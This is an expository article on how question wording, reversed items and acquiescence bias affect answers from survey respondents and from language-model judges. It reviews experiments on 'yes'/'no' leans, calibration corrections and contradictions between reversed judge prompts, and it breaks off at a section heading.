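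The bias also affected comparisons between groups. For the most widely reported fake news stories, the link between people's ideology and their belief in stories that suited it was 45% weaker with the reversed wording. Survey analysts often distrust absolute percentages but trust such comparisons because they assume the wording affects every group equally and its effect cancels out. Kalton and Schuman call this assumption reasonable in many cases but warn against relying on it uncritically. Reversing the statement in the crime experiment also changed how answers related to education.

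Findings about who acquiesces most are less certain than the overall effect. Hill and Roberts reported more acquiescence among people who were very conservative, very liberal, younger or less educated. They issued a correction about 14 respondents whose missing education data the survey company had coded as a large negative number. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* re-examined the work and attributed one relationship in the data to inattentive and fraudulent answers in the original survey panel. Attention checks alone did not fully screen out these answers, and someone who clicks "true" without reading produces the same pattern as someone inclined to agree.

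### How a balanced scale separates a trait from acquiescence

A balanced scale words half of its statements in each direction. To see how it works, think of a person's answer to one statement as the sum of four parts:

answer = general appeal of the statement ± the person's trait + the person's acquiescence + chance

A stronger trait raises the answer to a forward statement and lowers the answer to a reversed one by the same amount, while acquiescence raises both answers equally. For example, a person might rate ten statements about being outgoing from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), and average 1.5 on the five forward statements and −0.5 on the five reversed ones. Half the difference between these averages, 1.0, estimates how outgoing the person is. Half their sum, 0.5, estimates the person's acquiescence. The same formulas apply to a reversed pair, using the two answers instead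 of averages.

Ten statements give a better estimate than two partly because chance errors average out. If the error in each answer has a variance of 1, the error in the estimated trait has a variance of 0.5 with two statements and 0.1 with ten. Oddities of particular statements average out as well. For example, people may dislike calling themselves "quiet" for reasons unrelated to how outgoing they are. Half of that reluctance ends up in the estimate from a single pair, but only a tenth does with ten statements.

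Having many respondents also helps. If everyone dislikes the word "quiet" equally, the word doesn't change who scores as more outgoing than whom. The researcher can also see how readily the whole sample accepts each statement and adjust for it. With only one respondent and one pair of statements, the researcher has no other answers to compare and can't tell the effect of the word from the trait. A developer who asks one AI judge one pair of questions has a similar problem. Asking the pair about many texts can still rank them if the wording affects each text about equally, but it doesn't show where to set the threshold.

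A large sample also allows factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of answers that rise and fall together. A trait should raise agreement with forward statements and lower it with reversed ones, while acquiescence should raise agreement with both. In 1961, Messick and Jackson used this method on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a widely used personality test, and identified acquiescence and the wish to give socially desirable answers as the two main factors behind the variation in answers.

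Acquiescence is less constant than the formula assumes, however. According to Krosnick, a person's tendency to agree correlates at about 0.75 with the same tendency a month later, but at only about 0.35 after four years. On a single occasion, acquiescence on two sets of questions about different subjects correlates at an average of 0.34 for agree/disagree questions and 0.16 for yes/no questions, so an estimate from one set doesn't reliably predict the bias on another. People also show more similar acquiescence on two statements when the statements are close together in the questionnaire. Placing the two halves of a pair together therefore makes acquiescence more nearly equal, but it also makes the reversal easier to notice.

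Balancing a scale with opposite wordings can't recover the opinions of people who agree with everything. In *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) object that it places these people at or near the middle of the scale, although there is no reason to believe they belong there. A middle score can therefore reflect either a moderate opinion or a tendency to agree regardless of the question.

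### Misreading and careless answering

Critics argue that reversed items can introduce more error than they remove. *Assessing three sources of misresponse to reversed likert items* (2008) measured how often people chose the same side of the scale for a statement and its reversal. Across four experiments and an analysis of published data, this happened about 20% of the time, twice the rate found to be a problem in earlier simulations.

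These errors have several causes, and the way the author reverses a statement affects which ones can occur. Solís Salazar gives the example of "people are not honest", "people are dishonest" and "people are not dishonest". Baumgartner, Weijters and Pieters (2018), in *Misresponse to survey questions*, separate mistakes about the word "not", mistakes about an antonym, and failures to notice that a statement points the other way from the rest. One of their examples uses four statements about being talkative. An outgoing person who makes one of these mistakes consistently would answer as follows:

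| Statement | Correct answer | Overlooks "not" | Treats "quiet" like "talkative" | Assumes all statements point the same way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkative | Agree | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Not talkative | Disagree | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| Quiet | Disagree | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
| Not quiet | Agree | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |

The last column looks like acquiescence, but it shows someone who missed the reversal. An introvert who missed it would disagree with everything, while an acquiescent introvert would still agree. Balancing the wordings cancels the real opinion of a person who misses the reversal, just as it does for a judge that skips over "not".

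Such errors can also make a scale appear to measure two traits when it measures one. Suppose a scale's yes/no statements would correlate perfectly if everyone read them carefully, with answers split evenly between "yes" and "no". If a fifth of respondents overlook every reversal, the correlation between a forward and a reversed statement weakens from −1 to −0.6. Forward statements still correlate perfectly with each other, and so do reversed ones. A factor analysis can then produce a separate factor for the reversed statements, which a researcher may mistake for a second trait. Researchers studying scales with mixed wording often find a separate factor for the negative statements or have to add a "method factor" to account for them.

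Reversed statements can also produce less reliable answers even without a "not". Saris and colleagues gave random groups of Europeans statements about whether doctors "usually" or "rarely" do certain things. For two of the three topics, treating patients as equals and discussing treatments with them, reliability on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.59 with "usually" and about 0.45 with "rarely". They also argue that the extra effort of working out such statements may tire respondents and make their later answers worse.

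A balanced scale may measure a trait better than a one-way scale even if it is less reliable. When every statement points the same way, acquiescence pushes all of a person's answers in the same direction, making them look more consistent than the person's opinion is. Reversed statements remove some of this false consistency.

Weijters and Baumgartner (2012) review the benefits and drawbacks of reversed items in *Misresponse to reversed and negated items in surveys*. The benefits they list include controlling acquiescence, disrupting answers that have nothing to do with content, and covering the concept better. For example, asking about both sadness and happiness may cover more of a person's mood than asking only about sadness. The drawbacks they list are low reliability and complicated factor structures. They conclude that researchers should keep using reversed items, but with caution.

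### "Forbid" and "allow"

The best-known experiment on opposite wordings found that people leaned toward "no" rather than "yes". In 1941 Donald Rugg asked one group of Americans whether the government should allow public speeches against democracy, and another whether it should forbid them. *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* (Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh, 2013) reports that the share answering "no" to "forbid" was 21 percentage points higher than the share answering "yes" to "allow". With either verb, people were less willing to say "yes" than they would have been if the two questions were equivalent.

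Rugg himself thought that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent, according to Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*. On this view, the verb changes how people think about the issue. *Not forbidding isn't allowing* offers a different explanation, based on four experiments with 1,008 German adults. People who are indifferent to something may not want to forbid it or to endorse it by allowing it, so they answer "no" to both questions, which is consistent with their opinion.

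*The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (Holleman, 2006) reports ten experiments testing the idea that people with moderate views avoid both "yes, forbid" and "yes, allow" because these sound extreme. This accounted for only part of the difference between the two wordings. Answers to "allow" questions also had a less well-defined meaning, so people with the same opinion could give different answers. This made "allow" questions a less uniform measure of opinion than "forbid" questions.

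If people give different answers because they interpret "yes" and "no" differently, averaging the two wordings doesn't necessarily measure their opinions better. When an indifferent person says "no" to both, the balanced score is 0.5, which reasonably describes indifference. But if a person with a clear opinion says "no" to one question only because it is strongly worded, the average partly reflects that wording. The two answers alone don't show which of these happened.

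Researchers also can't assume that the effect will be the same size in the next study. Kamoen and colleagues describe a meta-analysis by Holleman that combined many forbid/allow experiments. The tendency to answer "no" was large on average, but it varied greatly between studies and sometimes reversed. Other pairs of words have often produced a tendency to answer "yes". For example, in one study of attitudes to unit pricing and other consumer matters, respondents agreed more with the positive form of seven of the twelve statements than they disagreed with the negative form.

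Kamoen and colleagues then tested whether particular words have consistent effects when people judge texts, a task unusually close to that of an LLM judge. In twelve experiments, with about 200 respondents each, Dutch speakers read a text and rated its quality. Random groups received positive statements ("the text is clear"), negative ones ("the text is unclear") or a scale running from one word to the other. The topics included organ donation and a teaching method, and the readers included schoolchildren and mostly elderly members of an epilepsy foundation.

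Five of the 13 word pairs tested showed a pull toward "no" that held across the experiments. For example, people rated a text as 0.59 points more personal, on a scale of about seven points, when the statement called it "impersonal" rather than "personal". Even this effect varied so much that a new experiment could easily find no difference or the opposite effect. The other eight pairs showed no general difference.

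In most cases, people gave the same ratings on the positive wording as on the scale that named both ends, but more favourable ratings on the negative wording, so the opposite wordings pulled their answers unequally. If the scale with both ends gives the right answer for "personal", the positive question is also right, and averaging it with the negative question introduces an error of about 0.3 points. The experiments show that averaging opposite wordings can move a rating away from two formats that agree with each other, though they don't prove that the scale with both ends is right. Kamoen and colleagues nevertheless found that all three wordings gave reliable answers and concluded that researchers may use any of them.

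### Asking where something falls on the scale

Researchers can also avoid statements that people agree or disagree with. They can ask "how would you rate your health overall?", with answers from "excellent" to "very bad", instead of asking whether people agree that "my overall health is excellent". Saris and colleagues call this an item-specific question, because the answers name positions on the scale the researcher wants to measure.

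Some survey researchers argue that agree/disagree questions add an unnecessary step. To respond to "I am usually happy", people first have to recognise that the question is about how often they are happy, then decide how often that is, and finally translate their answer into a degree of agreement. Even a careful person can go wrong at the last step. Someone who disagrees with "I am generally a happy person" might be unhappy, neither happy nor unhappy, or happy all the time and find "generally" too weak. Reversing the statement doesn't solve this, because disagreeing with the reversed version can be just as ambiguous.

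Saris and colleagues compared the formats in four experiments within the European Social Survey, which interviews representative samples across Europe. Respondents answered the same three questions on a topic twice, in different formats, with about an hour of other questions in between. This let the researchers split the variation in answers into the parts due to the opinion itself, the person's way of using the format, and random error. They called the opinion's share the question's quality. Quality is reliability (the share of variation that isn't random) multiplied by validity (the share of the non-random variation that comes from the opinion rather than the format).

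| Topic | Countries | Quality of item-specific questions | Quality of agree/disagree questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' behaviour (two of three questions) | 14 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.37–0.40 with "usually", 0.18–0.20 with "rarely" |
| The respondent's job | 10 | 0.76–0.82 | 0.58–0.64 (answers ran from "not at all true" to "very true") |
| How many immigrants to allow | 23 | 0.76–0.89 | 0.44–0.51 |
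| Consequences of immigration | 23 | 0.76–0.81 | 0.21–0.47 |

The advantage is large and appears for almost every question and country. Giving people more degrees of agreement to choose from lowered the quality of the agree/disagree questions. In the experiment on the consequences of immigration, their quality was about 0.45 with five options and between 0.21 and 0.32 with eleven.

One exception was the question of whether doctors keep the whole truth from their patients, where item-specific wording had a quality of 0.21, compared with 0.48 for the statement with "usually". Saris and colleagues suspect that respondents don't know what doctors withhold. In Belgium, the true/not-true format also did much better on the questions about jobs.

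A question's position in the interview also affected the results. In the experiment on how many immigrants to allow, the item-specific questions had a quality of 0.85 to 0.89 in the main questionnaire but only 0.76 or 0.77 when the same questions came later. The fairest comparison is between these later questions and the agree/disagree questions that also came later, which scored about 0.5. The item-specific questions still scored higher, but by less than in the headline figures.

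The evidence is less clear that item-specific questions do better because they prevent acquiescence. If people differ in how much they acquiesce, they should use the agree/disagree format differently, which would lower its validity. Its validity was lower in the immigration experiments, but in the experiment about jobs, validity was close to 1 in every format and the whole difference between formats came from random error. Saris and colleagues acknowledge that even the lower validity could have another cause, such as people having different but stable ideas about what "agree strongly" means.

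Earlier comparisons of agree/disagree and item-specific questions had given mixed results, with several favouring agree/disagree questions on reliability or validity. The debate has continued since. The American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, adopted item-specific wording for some of its questions, while Lelkes and Weiss (2015) titled their comparison of the formats *Much ado about acquiescence*.

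Item-specific questions can also introduce bias through the order of their answers. Krosnick reports that when people read a rating scale and its order affects their answers, they nearly always favour the options near the start, possibly because several neighbouring points seem acceptable and people stop at the first. A researcher who replaces "is this text clear?" with a scale from "very clear" to "very unclear" may therefore remove a pull toward "yes" but introduce one toward "very clear". Reversing the scale for half of the respondents would help balance this, again assuming the pull is equally strong in both orders.

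### Which lessons depend on human causes

How much of this applies to language models depends on why people acquiesce. Krosnick discusses three explanations: some people have an agreeable personality, some defer to an interviewer of higher social status, and some settle for a good-enough answer because a careful one takes too much effort. People in the last group may look for reasons to agree first and tire before they look for reasons to disagree. Others may ignore the question's content and agree to be polite.

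The evidence best supports the explanation based on effort. Acquiescence is more common when questions are difficult, when respondents are tired, among people with weaker cognitive skills, and in telephone interviews, where people may feel less accountable than they do face to face. Studies are evenly divided on whether acquiescence is related to social status, and its links with personality are weak. But effort can't be the whole explanation. If it were, people would acquiesce more on subjects that matter less to them, and they don't.

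The size of the human effect is therefore a poor guide to the size of any effect in a model. A model that answers each question in a separate call can't grow tired during a questionnaire, and it has no earlier run of statements to make it overlook a reversal. The 10% average, the greater acquiescence of tired respondents and the use of reversed items to keep people attentive all come from surveys of people. Experiments on models are needed to find out whether they favour "yes" at all.

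Other lessons depend on the meaning of the questions and would apply to any respondent. A respondent with no objection to a speech can decline both to forbid it and to endorse allowing it, and neither fatigue nor politeness is needed to explain those answers. "Disagree" is ambiguous when a statement names only one point on a scale. The difficulty people have with "not" falls between the two kinds of lesson, because effort may explain it in people, but a model could misread the word for other reasons.

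Models are easier than people to test with both wordings. Saris and colleagues cite research suggesting that people need at least 20 minutes to forget their first answer before they answer a related question, and most studies of acquiescence in public opinion have shown each person only one wording. A developer can give the same model both wordings in separate calls and so measure the pair gap for every text instead of only for a group.

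## Tests of how language models answer reversed questions

Tests on language models find large leans toward agreeing or disagreeing, but the direction differs between models and often between datasets. People lean toward agreeing by about ten percentage points. If models leaned the same way by a similar amount, a developer could ask each question in one wording and subtract a standard correction.

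### One question in five wordings

Braun looked for acquiescence in five models: two Llama models from Meta, Mistral-Small-24B, Google's Gemma-2-27B and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The models answered questions with two possible answers about legal texts. Seven tasks were in English (3,394 questions), one in German (755) and one in Polish (3,453). Some required legal judgment, such as spotting a void contract clause, while others were closer to linguistics, such as deciding whether a sentence is a definition. Each model answered every question in five wordings, each time in a separate request and with a single word:

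| Wording | Example | Answer that means "valid" |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | What kind of clause is this, "valid" or "void"? | Valid |
| Yes/no | Is this clause valid? | Yes |
| Agreement | Do you agree that this clause is valid? | Yes |
| Negated agreement | Don't you agree that this clause is valid? | Ambiguous |
| Disagreement | Do you disagree that this clause is valid? | No |

An acquiescent model should pick "valid" more often when the question becomes "is this clause valid?". In English, the yes/no wording instead raised the number of answers for the second option ("void" in the example) by 31% to 203%, depending on the model, and "do you agree" raised it by 29% to 187%. With "do you disagree", where "no" means the clause is valid, Braun reports that "no" became more common for four of the five models. Braun concludes that the models tend to answer "no" whatever it means. The German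 and Polish results showed no consistent pattern.

The result for "do you disagree" doesn't support that conclusion, because Braun compares "no" with the wrong neutral answer. In the neutral wording, Llama-3.1-8B chose the first option 2,915 times and the second option 479 times. The first option means the same as "no" to "do you disagree", so a consistent model would have said "no" 2,915 times. Llama-3.1-8B said it 1,390 times. Braun compares this with 479 and counts it as a rise of 190%, but compared with 2,915 it is a fall of 52%. All five models said "no" to this question less often than their neutral answers implied.

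Braun's counts can also be treated as a reversed pair, with "do you agree" and "do you disagree" as the two questions. The pair gap is then the two shares of "yes" added together, minus one:

| Model (English tasks) | First option in neutral wording | "Yes" to "do you agree" | "Yes" to "do you disagree" | Pair gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 67% | 59% | +0.26 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 80% | 42% | 78% | +0.20 |
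| Gemma-2-27B | 88% | 75% | 53% | +0.28 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 38% | 92% | +0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 42% | 57% | −0.02 |

Four of the five models lean toward "yes", by two to three times the human average of 0.10, and GPT-4o has almost no net lean. A model that overlooked the "dis" in "disagree" could also produce a positive gap, since it would answer "yes" equally often to both questions. That might explain much of the result for Llama-3.1-8B, but it can't explain the results for Mistral or Llama-3.3-70B, which answered "yes" to "do you disagree" about twice as often as to "do you agree", or more.

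One possible explanation for the drop in first-option answers is that the neutral question is itself biased. Braun always listed the same option first in it, so a model that prefers whatever comes first would choose that option too often, and would stop doing so when the question had no list. Some errors fit this explanation. On one task about confidentiality agreements, Mistral wrongly chose the first option 40 times in the neutral wording, and wordings that produced more "no" answers improved its accuracy. But on a task about non-compete clauses, Llama-3.3-70B made only nine such errors in the neutral wording, and the shift toward "no" answers lowered its accuracy.

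A small pair gap gives only limited reassurance that the form of a question isn't affecting a model's verdicts. GPT-4o's answers to the two opposite wordings nearly mirror each other, and averaging them gives the first option a share of 43%. The neutral question gives it 63%, so the form of the question changed the verdict on many texts without this showing in the pair gap.

### Why "don't you agree?" is a poor test

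Braun designed the five wordings partly in response to an older experiment. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) rewrote 176 questions from American opinion polls. One original question asked whether the country was more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak, and the new version began "Wouldn't you agree" and named only the first option. They collected 50 answers to each version from nine models of the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation. Six models chose the suggested option more often than they had with the original wording, by 2 to 18 percentage points. One chose it 12 points less often, and two showed no clear change.

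As a control, Tjuatja and colleagues also misspelled the original questions, which hardly affects people's answers. The "wouldn't you agree" wording moved GPT-3.5 Turbo 5.5 points toward the suggested option, while scrambling the letters inside words moved it 22.7 points away. Because the model is this sensitive to spelling, a shift of a few points is weak evidence that it tends to agree.

A "yes" to "don't you agree that this clause is valid?" usually means that the clause is valid, but Braun points out that the "not" makes the reply ambiguous. "Don't you agree" also shows which answer the speaker expects, so a "yes" could be deference to the user. In Braun's counts, changing "do you agree" to "don't you agree" raised the share of "yes" answers in English by 4 to 8 percentage points in every model.

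Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, found that many open and commercial models showed the same tendency, saying "yes" more often when a question contained an agreement-seeking phrase. Their analysis suggests that some of these tendencies already exist in pretrained models, before developers train them to be helpful, and that the later training doesn't fully remove them.

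Tjuatja and colleagues also tested 40 questions modelled on the "forbid" and "allow" experiments. The three Llama 2 models that had not been trained as chat assistants shifted by 42 to 60 points in the opposite direction from people. But some of the rewordings changed more than the verb. In one pair, the original question was whether voting was a privilege that could be limited, and the reworded one was whether it was a fundamental right that should not be forbidden. These claims differ enough that a person might reasonably reject both.

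### Correcting the answer words instead

A developer who can read a model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" may be able to correct a bias toward either answer without reversing the question. In *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* (2025), Bhatt and Ivanova tested two such corrections on 16 open models from four families. They used two sets of factual and common-sense questions in which "yes" and "no" were each correct half the time. One set asked whether a thing has a property, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun or whether a trolley does. The other gave a sentence of context, such as that Chao is making Yan's job easier, then asked whether Chao is helping Yan in one version and whether Chao is hindering Yan in another.

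They measured bias as the share of "yes" answers minus the share of "no" answers, so a model that always says "yes" scores +1. When each context comes with both questions, as with "helping" and "hindering", this score equals the average pair gap.

The direction of the bias depended on the questions and the prompt. When the prompt contained only the question, all four model families leaned toward "yes" on the first set of questions, but three of them leaned toward "no" on the second. Adding an instruction and two worked examples changed one family's slight lean toward "yes" on the first set to a lean toward "no". Models trained to follow requests (instruction tuning) were less biased on average than the versions without this training.

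The simpler of the two corrections assumes that a model has one general preference between "yes" and "no". Bhatt and Ivanova measured the probabilities of the two words without a question and subtracted this preference, on the log scale, from the answers to real questions. For the other correction, they calculated the average difference between the log probabilities of "yes" and "no" across 80% of the questions in the dataset and subtracted it from the difference for each of the remaining 20%. They repeated this until every question had been held out once.

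| Questions and prompt | Change in bias, no-question correction | Change in accuracy | Change in bias, dataset correction | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties, question only | −151% | −13.1% | −102% | +1.4% |
| Properties, with examples | −56% | +2.1% | −93% | +7.2% |
| Context, question only | −136% | −6.1% | −91% | +2.1% |
| Context, with examples | −208% | −0.9% | −106% | +5.3% |

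A change of −100% means the bias disappeared, and anything beyond that means it reversed. The no-question correction overshot in three of the four cases, and in the last row it left the bias slightly larger than before but in the opposite direction. The dataset correction removed nearly all the bias each time and made the models slightly more accurate.

Calibration on a dataset is therefore a serious alternative to asking both ways. It needs only one call per text, and it came with a measured gain in accuracy. But it requires the model's token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide, and a set of questions for which "yes" is the right answer half the time.

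The dataset correction needs balanced data, which is a problem for a harm filter. Suppose that 80% of a developer's texts are harmless, and that an unbiased judge gives each of these log-odds of −3 for "harmful" and each of the rest +3. The average is −1.8. The correction would remove this average as if it were a bias toward "no", adding 1.8 to every answer. A borderline text with log-odds of −1 would go from a 27% chance of being harmful to 69%, and the developer would block it.

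Opposite wordings can balance the right answers, because each text then contributes one question whose right answer is "yes" and one whose right answer is "no". A developer could ask both questions about a few hundred texts, estimate the average bias toward "yes", and then ask only one question about each later text and subtract the bias from its score. This would take less computation than asking both questions every time, but it also assumes that the bias stays the same on new texts. The reversals between Bhatt and Ivanova's datasets suggest that the developer would have to measure the bias again whenever the texts or the prompt changed.

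### Questions with a right answer

Tests with a known answer can show whether opposite wordings cause errors, and whether those errors are likely to cancel.

Takayama and colleagues tested synonyms, antonyms and agreement-seeking phrases, and found models particularly vulnerable to antonyms. "Harmful" and "safe" are antonyms, so a developer who replaces one with the other will probably get many contradictory answers.

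*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test. Practitioners in law, medicine and finance set the right answers for 594 cases, such as a person's description of a legal problem that belongs in the category "courts". Each yes/no question named either the right category or a wrong one, in a plain form ("is this a courts question?") or a negated form ("this is not a courts question, correct?"), so "yes" was the right answer exactly half the time.

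Nine open models averaged between 52% and 61% on the yes/no questions, where always answering "yes" would have scored 50%. The models did know something about the cases, because they were right 55% to 62% of the time on a neutral question with four categories, where guessing would score 25%. No model answered every yes/no question about even one case correctly, but each case had more than 54 of them, so the low averages are stronger evidence of poor performance.

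Most of the models did better when the right answer was "yes". Mistral 7B correctly answered all the questions whose right answer was "yes" in 31% of cases, and all those whose right answer was "no" in 0%. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 19% and 0.3%. Microsoft's Phi-3 showed a weak pattern in the other direction, with 0.5% and 2.2%.

Some of these errors may come from the negated questions. If someone asks "this is not a courts question, correct?", a person who agrees might reply "yes, correct" or "no, it isn't". Kim and colleagues count only "yes" as agreement. This problem, much like the one with "don't you agree", makes the yes/no results hard to interpret.

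The multiple-choice version had no negated questions, and the models chose among four options instead of answering "yes" or "no". With no added premise, Mistral 7B chose the right category 88% of the time when the question named it and 28% of the time when the question named a wrong one. A pull toward the word "yes" can't explain this difference, so the model must favor the option named in the question. This is closer to acquiescence in the survey sense, although some of the questions also invited agreement by ending in "correct?" or "right?".

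Larger models were much less susceptible. The difference between naming the right category and naming a wrong one was 50 points for Llama 3.1 8B but only 6 for the 70B version. It fell from 60 to 19 points between the smaller and larger Mistral models, and from 60 to 34 between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models.

Opposite wordings can cancel this kind of pull, but a test with simple arithmetic shows effects they would not cancel. In *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) wrote 300 problems comparing two people, for example by how much time each spent on home maintenance. Six models had to say whether the second person's total was more than, less than or equal to the first person's. Each prompt was either neutral or contained the word "more", "less" or "equal", in a direct question or in a remark about what one of the people often does.

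The models' wrong answers tended to match the cue word in the prompt. When "equal" was wrong, the models rarely chose it with the neutral prompt, but they chose it up to 94% of the time when the prompt contained "equal". "More" and "less" had the same kind of effect. Even with the neutral prompt, the models had a strong preference for "more". When "more" was wrong, Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose it 26% of the time, and the small model Qwen2.5-3B chose it 93% of the time.

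Averaging a question about "more" with a question about "less" would tend to cancel the effect of the cue but not the existing preference for "more". To remove that preference, an experimenter would also have to swap the two people, so that "more" becomes the answer for the opposite fact. A judge with a standing preference for "harmful" has the same problem, but a swap isn't possible for a text about poison because it has no second person.

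Letting the models reason in writing before they answered reduced the drift more than anything else Shafiei and colleagues tried. Free-form reasoning worked better than reasoning in a fixed format.

### Fairness tests in both wordings

An average can also hide a large difference between wordings. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, reworded tests of social bias so that each asked about both a favourable and an unfavourable trait. One test, BBQ, describes two people from different groups and asks which has the trait, without giving enough information to tell. The right answer is "unknown". The bias score is positive if the model tends to choose the stereotyped answer and negative if it tends to choose the opposite.

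Across eight models, bias was on average twice as large for unfavourable questions. Llama-3.2-3B had more extreme results on questions about disability, scoring +28 for unfavourable questions and −13 for favourable ones. The model would produce this pattern if it tended to name the disabled person whichever trait the question asked about. The average of the two scores, about +7, may be a fair estimate of the model's attitude with that tendency cancelled out, but it does not predict well how the model will answer someone who asks only the unfavourable question.

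Lim and colleagues found that existing prompts for reducing bias lowered average bias but often left the gap between wordings in place. Their own method shows the model the alternative wording, asks it to write guidelines for a fair answer, and then has it revise its first answer. On BBQ, this cut the gap by 92% and the bias score by 93%. The method resembles asking both questions in one prompt, but the guidelines and the revision could each account for part of the improvement, so the result doesn't show what the opposite wording does on its own.

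### Descriptions of gains and losses

Rewording the facts has a more predictable effect on models than reversing a yes/no question. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave six models variants of the problem in which a safe option saves 200 of 600 people. Every scenario appeared once in terms of gains and once in terms of losses. When the models saw only the scenario, all six chose the safe option less often in the loss wording, as people do. The difference ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-4.1 chose the safe option every time in the gain wording and 38% of the time in the loss wording.

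The difference was usually smaller when the models could first read more about the options, and for GPT-4.1 it fell from 62 points to 4. But most of the extra details counted against the gamble, so they gave the models another reason to choose the safe option in either wording.

All six models answered without reasoning first, and Chandramouli and Gernand switched off Gemini's reasoning step to ensure this. They cite a 2026 comparison of 20 models in which conversational models, but not reasoning models, were sensitive to gain-loss wording. A developer might therefore reduce this effect more by using a reasoning model than by asking the question again in the opposite wording. It is less clear that reasoning would remove a lean toward "yes" or "no", because Huang found that in moral dilemmas it changed the kind of bias without eliminating it.

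Gain-loss wording also affects advice. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), Chandramouli and Gernand compared prompts that gave the chance of a good outcome with prompts that gave the matching chance of not getting one. The wording changed the kind of recommendation in about a third of the matched sets. Most of these changes were to or from "uncertain", and few were reversals.

Even when a change in wording shifts models' answers in the same direction, the size of the shift differs widely. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models on two logically equivalent versions of a group-voting problem. One option received 4.3% of the choices in one version and 68.8% in the other, and the effect varied considerably between model families.

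### Why a standard discount fails

The direction of bias on yes/no questions is unreliable. Most of the models in *Framing QA* lean toward "yes", while *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* reports a consistent negative bias in a comparison of two-option answers with continuous ratings. The two findings may concern different things, because one of the second paper's two tasks was judging the sentiment of texts, where "negative" describes the text rather than a "no" answer. Huang also found biases of different kinds and directions among ten more recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

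Braun's data show what would go wrong with a fixed correction. These are the pair gaps for "do you agree" and "do you disagree" in all three languages:

| Model | English | German | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.26 | −0.04 | +0.27 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.17 |
| Gemma-2-27B | +0.28 | +0.16 | +0.07 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.30 | +0.34 | +0.62 |
| GPT-4o | −0.02 | 0.00 | +0.32 |

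Suppose a developer measures Mistral's lean on the English tasks, assumes that the pull is equal in both questions, and subtracts half the gap, or 10 percentage points, from its share of "yes" answers. By the same reasoning, its share of "yes" answers on the German task is already about 7 points too low, so the correction would leave it 17 points too low. A correction based on GPT-4o's English answers would leave its lean of 0.32 in Polish unchanged. Either the language or the task could explain these differences, since both vary, but a developer who moves a judge to new material faces the same uncertainty.

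This is the main argument for asking both questions about every text. The developer doesn't have to know whether the judge favours "yes" or "no", and the correction can vary between texts. For the bias to cancel, it still has to be about equally strong in both questions, which none of these experiments establishes.

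## Tests of LLM judges with reversed questions

The contradictory GPT-5 verdicts on the violent video game come from an experiment in which Hwang and colleagues asked 14 judges both questions in a reversed pair. The experiment shows how often the two answers conflict and in which direction, but not whether combining them gives better verdicts.

### Fourteen judges and four tasks

The judges were four Llama 3 models from Meta, six Qwen 2.5 models from Alibaba and four OpenAI models, of which GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini were the newest. They assessed 1,000 answers for truthfulness, 300 responses to jailbreak attempts, 1,000 texts for toxicity and 1,000 sentences for grammar. Each prompt gave the judge a role, such as "strict safety evaluator", and told it to think step by step, write a one-sentence rationale and finish with "Yes" or "No". The two prompts in each pair differed only in the word that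 reversed the question, so giving the same answer to both counted as a contradiction.

These are the percentages of contradictory pairs for half of the judges. The last column is the pair gap over all four tasks, calculated from the study's own score for agreement:

| Judge | Truthfulness | Jailbreaks | Toxicity | Grammar | Average | Pair gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 6.8 | 5.7 | −0.02 |
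| GPT-5 | 5.6 | 10.7 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 5.8 | −0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.3 | 11.0 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 7.0 | +0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 7.4 | 7.9 | +0.05 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.8 | 12.7 | 70.9 | 4.3 | 26.4 | −0.07 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.7 | 63.0 | 44.9 | 45.4 | 59.5 | −0.36 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.4 | 80.1 | 34.2 | 91.6 | 66.3 | 0.00 |

A judge that tossed a coin for every answer would contradict itself half the time. Llama 3.2 1B contradicted itself on 92% of the grammar pairs, so it must have been following a pattern, such as giving nearly every question the same answer or treating "incorrect" as "correct".

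When judging toxicity, Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 70.9% of the texts, compared with 5.7% of the same texts for the next smaller Qwen model and 8.3% for the next larger one. Hwang and colleagues don't explain this outlier. The 14B model contradicted itself only 4.3% of the time on grammar, so testing it on grammar alone would not have revealed the problem.

Chance explains little of this disagreement for GPT-5-mini, the only judge checked for random variation. Its verdicts disagreed on 0.8% of items across three runs with identical prompts, compared with 5.7% when the question changed.

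Averaged over all the judges, contradictions were more common for jailbreaks and truthfulness (about 25% each) than for toxicity and grammar (17% to 18%). Each task had its own kind of reversal, so the difference could come from the subject or from how the question was reversed.

### Which judges favour "yes"

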